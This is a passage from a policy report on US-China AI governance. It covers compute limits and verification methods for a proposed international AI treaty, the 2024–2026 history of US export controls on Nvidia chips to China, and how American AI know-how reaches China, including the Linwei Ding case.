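| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
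| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

A common rule of thumb for estimating the computation in a training run is to multiply six by the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A university training a model with 8 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would use 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the limit for a new model. It would have to submit its code and data, use only training methods on an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The run would take about 27 hours on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their top speed.

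A company could not train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, because the run would need 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the limit. Meta released a model of roughly that size in 2024. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, and concedes that the limit is far below the compute used to train frontier models that MIRI's researchers did not yet consider dangerous. MIRI set it low because nobody can reliably predict what a training run will produce and because better algorithms get more out of each operation. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher, but would also limit how fast a finished AI may run.

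The draft lets people keep using existing models, which was safer in 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues judged that using the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up the path to superintelligence. AI has since taken over most of Anthropic's programming. If a permitted model can do AI research, people can use it to help build superintelligence even in a data center that does no training, so inspectors would have to check what people ask the model to do. Scher and colleagues don't know how hard that would be, and warn that it might become impossible.

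### Limiting ability instead of computation

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit computation instead because abilities are hard to predict. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, revise those limits over time, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score.

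Perplexity is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it fairly well before a training run. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could, for example, make a model slightly worse at predicting text while leaving its skill at hacking intact. Kaplan added that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Companies that trust each other a little might find the measure useful, but a treaty between rivals needs one that works even when a developer is trying to cheat.

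### Counting the chips

Inspectors could count most AI chips from business records. Nvidia designs the great majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data center. A broken chip would count as working until someone certified its destruction.

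The records are much less complete for China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. Chinese companies such as Huawei also make AI chips, and American inspectors could see their production records only if Beijing let them. A government that wanted to cheat could understate its factories' output or report working chips as scrap.

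Taiwan would have to let inspectors into its factories, but Beijing would object to Taiwan signing the treaty as a country. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent for inspections without signing. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### Finding them

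Chips turn electricity into heat, so large groups of them are hard to hide from satellites, which can detect power lines, substations and warm roofs. Intelligence agencies can already find them this way. The times below come from Scher and colleagues and assume the chips run at half their top speed. The power figures are based on the 700 watts that one H100 draws and leave out cooling.

| H100s in one place | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find |
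|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Possibly quite hard |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Hard |

The draft requires owners to register any group of chips larger than 16 H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, so satellites will not find them. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every such group, but the accompanying timetable allows two years for the smallest. The difference may not matter much for a single small group, which would train slowly. But 63 groups of 16 chips, none large enough to require registration, could together reach the draft's limit on training compute in 12 days if they trained one model over the internet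 without losing speed. The draft therefore bans research on training methods that work across scattered sites.

A state could also hide a large data center where people expect heavy power use, such as at an old aluminum smelter. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to smelters. Beijing itself might not know about every violation. During China's campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, local officials in some provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials in a city with a prized AI company might likewise be tempted to hide its violations.

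### Inspecting data centers

Inspection needs little new technology. The IAEA already watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place. The draft would have governments update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Military and intelligence data centers could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring, which would make them the obvious places to cheat.

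The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year of suspicious undeclared sites in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the governing council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, but no member used that procedure in the convention's first 25 years. The same rule would be easy to add to the AI draft, but Washington and Beijing might then refuse to sign.

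### Confirming what a chip was used for

An inspector in a registered data center can see that the chips are running, but not whether they are running a finished model for customers or training a banned one. Meters on the power and network cables give some clues. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could require slow cables. Reinforcement learning weakens this check because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

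A stronger method is to repeat some of the work. The operator keeps a log of everything the chips did and saves copies of the model at various stages. Inspectors pick part of the logged work at random, rerun it on machines they trust, and compare the results. An operator could cheat by leaving banned work out of the log and claiming that the chips were idle, so inspectors would also need an independent measure of how busy each chip was. Rerunning the work would also require the operator to show foreigners some valuable code and data.

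Chips could do much of this checking. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation behind a model, and licenses that expire after a set amount of use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the following year. Until such chips exist, their draft would station inspectors at data centers or require owners to switch their chips off.

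### Catching secret sites

Finding hidden projects would depend mostly on spies and informants. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people and notice when several vanish from their usual jobs. The draft also promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Such a secret can last for many years. After signing the 1972 ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret program to make them. Western governments learned how large the program was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, 17 years after the signing. The ban had no inspections, so this case doesn't show how well a treaty with inspections would work. But a secret AI project could be much smaller, and a delay of 17 years in discovering it would be far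 too long.

### Could the hardware itself be the inspector?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious version of self-checking chips. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case beside a small "guarantee processor", which could report what the chip had done or block work that broke agreed rules. If someone opened the case, the device would disable itself. Companies already sell security processors, and open-source projects have published designs that anyone can study. No one has shown that a case can keep out a government with months to work on it.

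Neither country would trust a device that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest either designing the device jointly, with every choice explained, or using two guarantee processors, one from each side, and locking the chip whenever their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Each side could also build the protective cases for the other's chips. But Aarne and Petrie would not let one side supply all the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because the supplier might use a hidden flaw to restrict those chips in ways nobody had agreed to.

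Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Suppose they took apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If a cheater had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 altered devices, it would be only about 10%. Random inspection therefore protects well against a large illegal training run, which needs many chips, but poorly against the theft of a model, for which a single altered device may be enough.

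### Location tracking and the H20 dispute

The United States and China have already quarreled over a much simpler device. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, told Reuters that month that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks. All three proposals were meant to prevent smuggling, not to verify a treaty.

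One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends a question that can be answered only with that chip's secret key, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. The owner can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster than light. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the key and leave it in Singapore on another device.

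On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market that Washington had just said Nvidia could sell there again. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' demands and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. The report made China's suspicion more plausible, though it didn't show that the H20 had a backdoor. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software for customers to install.

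If Washington can use a signal from a chip to confirm its location, it could also use those signals to map Chinese data centers, which would help it plan an attack on them. It could use an off switch meant to enforce an agreement to shut down Chinese companies' chips in a crisis over Taiwan. A chip's Chinese owner can't easily confirm that it reports only its location, because an American company writes the software and can update it. China would also get little in return, since American companies don't train their frontier models on Chinese chips.

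The dispute is good evidence that Beijing would reject monitoring devices that only Americans control, but much weaker evidence about devices that both countries design and both have to accept. Beijing had another motive for casting doubt on the H20, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. An older parallel is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A study of nuclear safety cooperation described in the same review found that sharing the more complex technologies took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. The guarantee processor is a complex technology of this kind, and the two governments would need to build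 it before they had much trust.

### What happens when someone cheats?

Many skeptics think governments will break any AI treaty that nobody can enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The temptation to break a treaty could be greater with AI. Patell and Guest, writing about American promises of restraint, point out that the consequences of breaking a promise may look serious today but trivial to a government about to gain overwhelming power.

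Scher and colleagues reply by putting enforcement into the treaty. Members would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of a country trying to build superintelligence, and the other members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and it could still be attacked later if it tried to build superintelligence.

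These terms might restrain a small country, but they are much less convincing between the United States and China. Neither is likely to bomb the other's data centers without a very strong reason, and each can veto any finding against itself. In practice, the main penalty for cheating would be that the other country resumed racing too. Scher and colleagues also argue that both sides would lose a race to superintelligence, so the incentive to cheat is an illusion. That argument holds for a leader who expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control, but a leader who expects to control it still has a reason to cheat.

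If, for illustration, a government valued successful cheating ten times as much as it feared the penalty for getting caught, inspections would need more than a 10/11 chance (about 91%) of detecting cheating to deter it. No single method described here is likely to be that reliable, but five independent methods that each had a 40% chance of catching a secret project would together have a 92% chance. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes independence, and a government that hid a project well enough to fool satellites would probably also screen its staff and falsify its electricity records.

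The two governments can begin before settling all of this. In the early stages that Scher and colleagues sketch, the United States and China would tell each other where their data centers are, give notice of very large training runs and test ways of checking chips. A trial at one data center in each country, running only old models, would put few secrets at risk. It would also show whether inspectors could tell when an operator had been told to cheat as part of the test.

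## Why did the United States change course on selling Nvidia chips to China?

The entente strategy needs the United States and its allies to keep the best AI chips out of China for years. Between December 2024 and November 2026, Washington tightened its rules on these chips four times and loosened them three times:

| Date | What Washington did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
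| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed sales of the much stronger H200, with a 25% charge | Looser |
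| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers | Tighter |

These changes had several causes. Trade negotiators needed something to offer China, which dominates the supply of rare earths. Nvidia lobbied for sales, and Trump's officials disagreed about whether selling helped or hurt. But the Chinese government limited what its companies could buy, so China got far fewer chips than the United States was willing to sell.

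### How the rules measure a chip

The controls in force in 2024 dated from October 2022 and October 2023. The second set kept the license requirement for all of China and closed loopholes in the first, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained when it came out. It gives each chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

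A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Exporting data center chips that score 4,800 or more to China requires a license, which the US government denied by default in 2024.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limit. The chip does about 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 296 × 8, or 2,368. It does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so the score is the same. The rule also covers many data center chips that score 2,400 or more, and Nvidia surely meant the H20 to fall below that threshold, which it does by 32 points. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores 15,832, or 3.3 times the main limit. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for the H200 by assuming the chip can skip some multiplications by zero, but the rule doesn't count that shortcut.

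TPP measures only arithmetic, and a chip running a finished model spends much of its time waiting for data. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Take a model with 70 billion weights stored in one byte each, or 70 gigabytes:

| | H20 | H200 | H200 ÷ H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TPP** | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 |
| **Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second)** | 4,000 | 4,800 | 1.2 |
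| **Most tokens per second for one user** | 57 | 69 | 1.2 |

The last row is the bandwidth divided by 70. The H20 can compute fast enough to generate about 2,100 tokens per second, but its memory can supply the weights only 57 times a second. For a single user, the H200 is therefore only 20% faster than the H20, although its score is nearly seven times as high.

The H200 outperforms the H20 when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip then produces a token for each of them every time it reads the weights. In this simplified case, the H20 reaches its maximum arithmetic speed at about 37 users and the H200 at about 206. Training processes very large batches of text, so the H200 has close to its full advantage there. The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for running models, including in the part of reinforcement learning where a model generates thousands of attempts at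 a task.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth, so officials had evidently noticed that TPP doesn't measure bandwidth. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and supplier orders it no longer needed.

In July the administration changed its mind and told Nvidia it would grant the licenses. Trump confirmed in August that the government would take 15% of the revenue from the sales. The arrangement was legally doubtful because American law forbids charging a fee for an export license, and the government published no regulation to support it.

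The government's 15% share of sales also raised very little money. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter that ended on July 27, and its H20 sales in the following quarter came to about $50 million. The government's share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls, issued the formal rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Under the rule, the bureau would now consider each application on its merits if the chip scored below 21,000 TPP and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes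 per second.

AMD's chip scores about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit two existing products rather than working out how much computing power China could safely have.

The rule set many conditions. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay any American order, and shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what the company had shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment in the United States.

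The testing requirement also let the government collect the 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips had to enter the United States for testing before they went to China, so the government charged a tariff when they arrived. It probably taxed the import because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chips sent to China directly from abroad still faced a presumption of refusal, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

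### Beijing keeps the chips waiting

When the January rule came out, White House AI adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a headline in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing was holding up their deliveries.

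In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society attributed the delay to a conflict between Chinese AI companies, which wanted the computing power, and security officials, who feared that buying it would deepen China's dependence on American technology. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies added that buying H200s would make China more reliant on Taiwan, where TSMC makes them.

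Beijing had treated the H20 in much the same way. After the backdoor dispute in the summer of 2025, it urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, and in September regulators told them to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

In July 2026, Chinese officials settled on a compromise, according to the technology publication The Information. They told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give Chinese processors priority for running models. This directed the scarce H200s to training, where Chinese chips still can't match them. Companies can run models on weaker hardware, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would keep most of the market for chips used that way.

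The first H200s reached China in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026. They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia wrote in its quarterly filing that it had shipped only a fraction of what its licenses allowed because the Chinese government had restricted the sales. It had also taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200s as demand fell, and had paid the whole 25% tariff because it could not pass the cost on to customers.

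Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

Many more chips may be stored just outside mainland China, in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, put the number of H200s there at around 600,000. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

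The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters came to at most $3.3 billion, or about 110,000 chips. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, they may have reached Hong Kong some other way, or the sources may be wrong. If the chips are in Hong Kong under license, they have already passed the American controls, which treat Hong Kong as part of China, so only Beijing is keeping them from the mainland.

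### What rare earths had to do with it

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and disk drives. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks, some car factories in the United States and Europe stopped work because they couldn't get magnets.

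American and Chinese negotiators reached a truce in London in June, and Washington reopened H20 sales the next month. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the chips had been part of the trade deal over magnets. His statement is fairly strong evidence that China's leverage worked, because he was an official on the side that gave way.

China announced much broader controls in October 2025, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, both backed down. China suspended the new controls until November 2026, and Trump approved the H200 less than six weeks after the meeting.

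The link between rare earths and chip sales is weaker this time. If Beijing had given up its rare-earth controls to get H200s, it would hardly have kept the chips out afterwards. It may have wanted Washington to drop the restriction as a matter of principle, or Trump may have offered something Beijing had not asked for. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had also lobbied for the decision for months.

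Rare earths came up again when Washington tightened the controls in November 2026. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry promised to respond if the United States enforced the new rule. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) noted that a deadline in the minerals deal was near. BigGo Finance reported that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain a trade truce that expires in January 2027 but did not settle the dispute over rare earths.

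To keep tight chip controls for years, the United States would therefore need other sources of magnets or a public willing to tolerate factory closures. Paul Triolo argued in the DigiChina forum that the United States can't end its dependence on Chinese rare earths quickly or painlessly. If he is right, China will keep this leverage for much of the period in which supporters of entente expect AI to become decisive.

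### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies have also obtained Nvidia's chips without Washington's permission. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That central estimate is larger than the roughly 110,000 licensed H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold in 2026.

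On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. The same day, Trump announced that the government would allow H200 sales to China. Prosecutors had good reason to bring the case, because the smugglers had lied about what they were shipping and where it was going. But it must have been hard for anyone abroad to tell whether Washington considered the H200 dangerous.

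Judging by prices, smuggling does not appear to have made up for the controls. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips, which Washington has not allowed China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted, prices would be much closer to those in other countries. But higher demand for AI can also raise prices, and Beijing's own limits contributed to the H200 shortage.

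Renting chips abroad is easier, and until November 2026 it was largely legal. American export rules applied when a chip was moved, and a programmer in Beijing could use a server in Malaysia without moving any chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips went to countries like Malaysia. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would replace the rule but took 18 months to do so, and in that time billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies, as AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports.

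The January 2026 rule gave Chinese companies an odd incentive to put their data centers in China. Washington would consider allowing H200 sales for a Chinese company's data center in Shenzhen but would by default refuse them for the same company's data center in Malaysia. The company could avoid this restriction by renting computing power in Malaysia from someone else.

### The rule of November 2026

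Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data center anywhere in the world needs an American license for advanced chips if it will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a license, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. American companies' data centers in those five countries are exempt from the second requirement if the exporters file reports.

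According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 chips. At half their top speed, those chips would take about 15 days to do the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose as the limit for training a new model. The threshold is therefore low enough to affect any serious training project.

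The rule has some gaps. It counts only linked data centers together, so a Chinese company might be able to rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected sites, although training one model across them would be difficult. It also exempts systems that recommend products and videos, which ByteDance and Alibaba operate on a huge scale. An inspector would have trouble proving that servers rented for recommendations were also used to train a chatbot. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, so the rule's effect on Chinese AI developers isn't known yet.

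A scandal strongly influenced the timing. Huang had resigned days earlier after reports of an affair with a woman who worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible diversion of chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. Megaspeed says it obeys all export laws. Huang had been the best-known advocate of selling to China. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the revelations had called the case for selling to China into question and that "the pendulum" was now swinging toward tighter controls.

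The administration was openly divided. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" here means AI in general), Commerce emphasized that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed that it be issued. Bessent, who is in charge of the AI dialogue with China, also runs a department that helped write the restriction China objected to most.

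Asked about the split, Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both were acceptable. He has often threatened or imposed technology restrictions before important meetings, so he may have intended the rule partly as leverage. If he did, nothing announced in Shenzhen suggests that Xi made concessions in return for its removal.

### Did selling keep China dependent?

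Huang argued for selling in April 2026, calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Programmers who use Nvidia's software have to rewrite much of their code to switch to another company's chips. Each sale to Alibaba also deprives Huawei of revenue it could use to improve its products. When the Bureau of Industry and Security released the January rule, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, similarly said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem". Trump also cited jobs and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

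This argument was right about what Chinese companies would want. They paid triple prices for H200 servers, and Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules. The orders were worth more than $35 billion at list prices, over ten times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales that year.

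But the argument did not account for the Chinese government, which understood the plan and refused to go along with it. In July 2025 Lutnick had said publicly that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a strong reason to ration the chips. It let in enough H200s to help Chinese companies train models but reserved most of the work of running those models for Chinese chips, so the sales did little to hold back Huawei.

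The sales also did not earn much. A 25% tariff on at most $3.3 billion in sales would bring in about $800 million, a trivial amount for a government that spends around $7 trillion a year. Nvidia expected so little from China that it left data center chip sales there out of its forecasts, and its total revenue still doubled in a year.

### Did selling give away the American advantage?

Opponents of the sales think computing power is the United States' main advantage over China. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called China America's "foremost enemy" and said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to it. That was true of the full Blackwell data center chips but, after December 2025, not quite true of the H200. By the autumn of 2026 Nvidia had begun shipping a newer generation,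 Vera Rubin, which left the H200 two generations behind.

The damage was small in practice, largely because Beijing held back. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China were $2.4 billion in their best quarter, compared with $89 billion in worldwide data center sales the quarter before. The January rule would have allowed far more sales to China. If Beijing had let in all 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, its companies would have had more than five times as many H200s as Nvidia's booked sales suggest. Because the policy is safe only as long as Beijing declines the chips, it gives Washington little control over the result. Beijing could still change its mind if its shortage of computing power gets worse.

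The graphics cards raise a different problem for the opponents, because limiting each chip's performance does not limit the total. If we assume that each RTX Pro 5500 has a TPP just under 4,800, then 3 million of them would have as much combined TPP as about 900,000 H200s. They would be much worse for training because data moves between them slowly, but they could run models for a very large number of people. Washington has argued for a year about a few hundred thousand H200s, while Chinese companies have ordered these cards within the rules.

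Each side was partly right. The companies did want Nvidia's chips, and the H200 was much more useful for training than anything China could make. But both sides overestimated how much American policy could do without Beijing's cooperation.

### What a strategy of steady controls would need

The decisions to loosen chip controls in July and December 2025 both came out of Trump's trade negotiations, so together they count as little more than one piece of evidence against the entente premise. The November 2026 rule is weak evidence for the premise, because a scandal and a feud between departments would have made a rule like it likely even if the government had no lasting plan.

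How Washington made the changes may be more revealing, because its methods let it act within days and reverse itself just as fast. It imposed the H20 restriction by notifying Nvidia, lifted it with a private assurance, and never published a regulation for the 15% payment. But Amodei's plan depends on denying China chips until it is too late for Chinese industry to catch up. That probably requires keeping the same policy through several trade disputes and at least one presidential election.

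Switching between loose and strict controls may also be worse for the United States than consistently keeping either. Chips delivered during a few permissive months keep working for years after the rules tighten, and the threat of another cutoff gives Chinese companies a reason not to rely on American suppliers. China can therefore buy American chips whenever the rules allow it while developing its own industry as it would under permanent strict controls.

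Supporters of controls can reply that the main restriction has stayed in place. Since 2022 no administration has allowed China to buy Nvidia's best chips of the time, first the H100 and later the full Blackwell data center chips, although China could legally buy cut-down versions such as the H800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2024. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" but with a clear long-term trend, and most of the reversals concerned chips that were already behind the best. This is a fair point, and it means the record doesn't refute the premise. But the H200 was still far better for training than anything China could buy at home, and Washington offered it to settle a dispute that had little to do with AI.

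Congress could write the controls into law so that a president could not trade them away for magnets or soybean orders. The coalition would then lose some of its bargaining power, because the entente strategy also relies on offering China access to chips in return for accepting the coalition's terms.

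## How do American AI capabilities reach China?

Chip controls can preserve an American lead only if American AI itself is hard to copy. Much of what makes a frontier model good can reach China without any hardware. Spies and dishonest employees can steal files, Chinese companies can train on American models' answers, researchers can change jobs, and anyone can read a published paper.

### What there is to steal

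People often speak of "stealing an AI model", but a thief could take several different things:

| | What the thief gets | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | A working copy of the model to run, study and strip of its safeguards | The ability to build a better one |
| **Code** | Programs that train models and make thousands of chips work together | Chips, training data and often the skill to adapt the programs |
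| **Know-how** | Knowledge of which data, methods and settings worked, and which failed | Chips, training data and time |

Model weights are the bulkiest AI secrets to steal. A model with a trillion weights stored in one byte each takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. If the developer limits traffic leaving the machines that store the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days, and someone may notice. The limit doesn't protect know-how, because an engineer can memorize a good training recipe.

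Better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests, a Chinese company using year-old methods could steal the latest improvements and do as much as it previously could with three times as many chips.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of American AI secrets for use in China began at Google in May 2022. Over about a year, the software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. His 2024 indictment describes how he pasted the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded those.

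The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The Justice Department's list of the secrets includes code and know-how, but no model weights. The secrets could have helped a Chinese company build a better data center, but the company would still have needed chips.

Ding hoped to get rich. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official quoted in The Wire China, was struck by how openly Ding advertised the technology in China. Google alerted the FBI, and agents searched Ding's home in January 2024, about 20 months after the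 first uploads.
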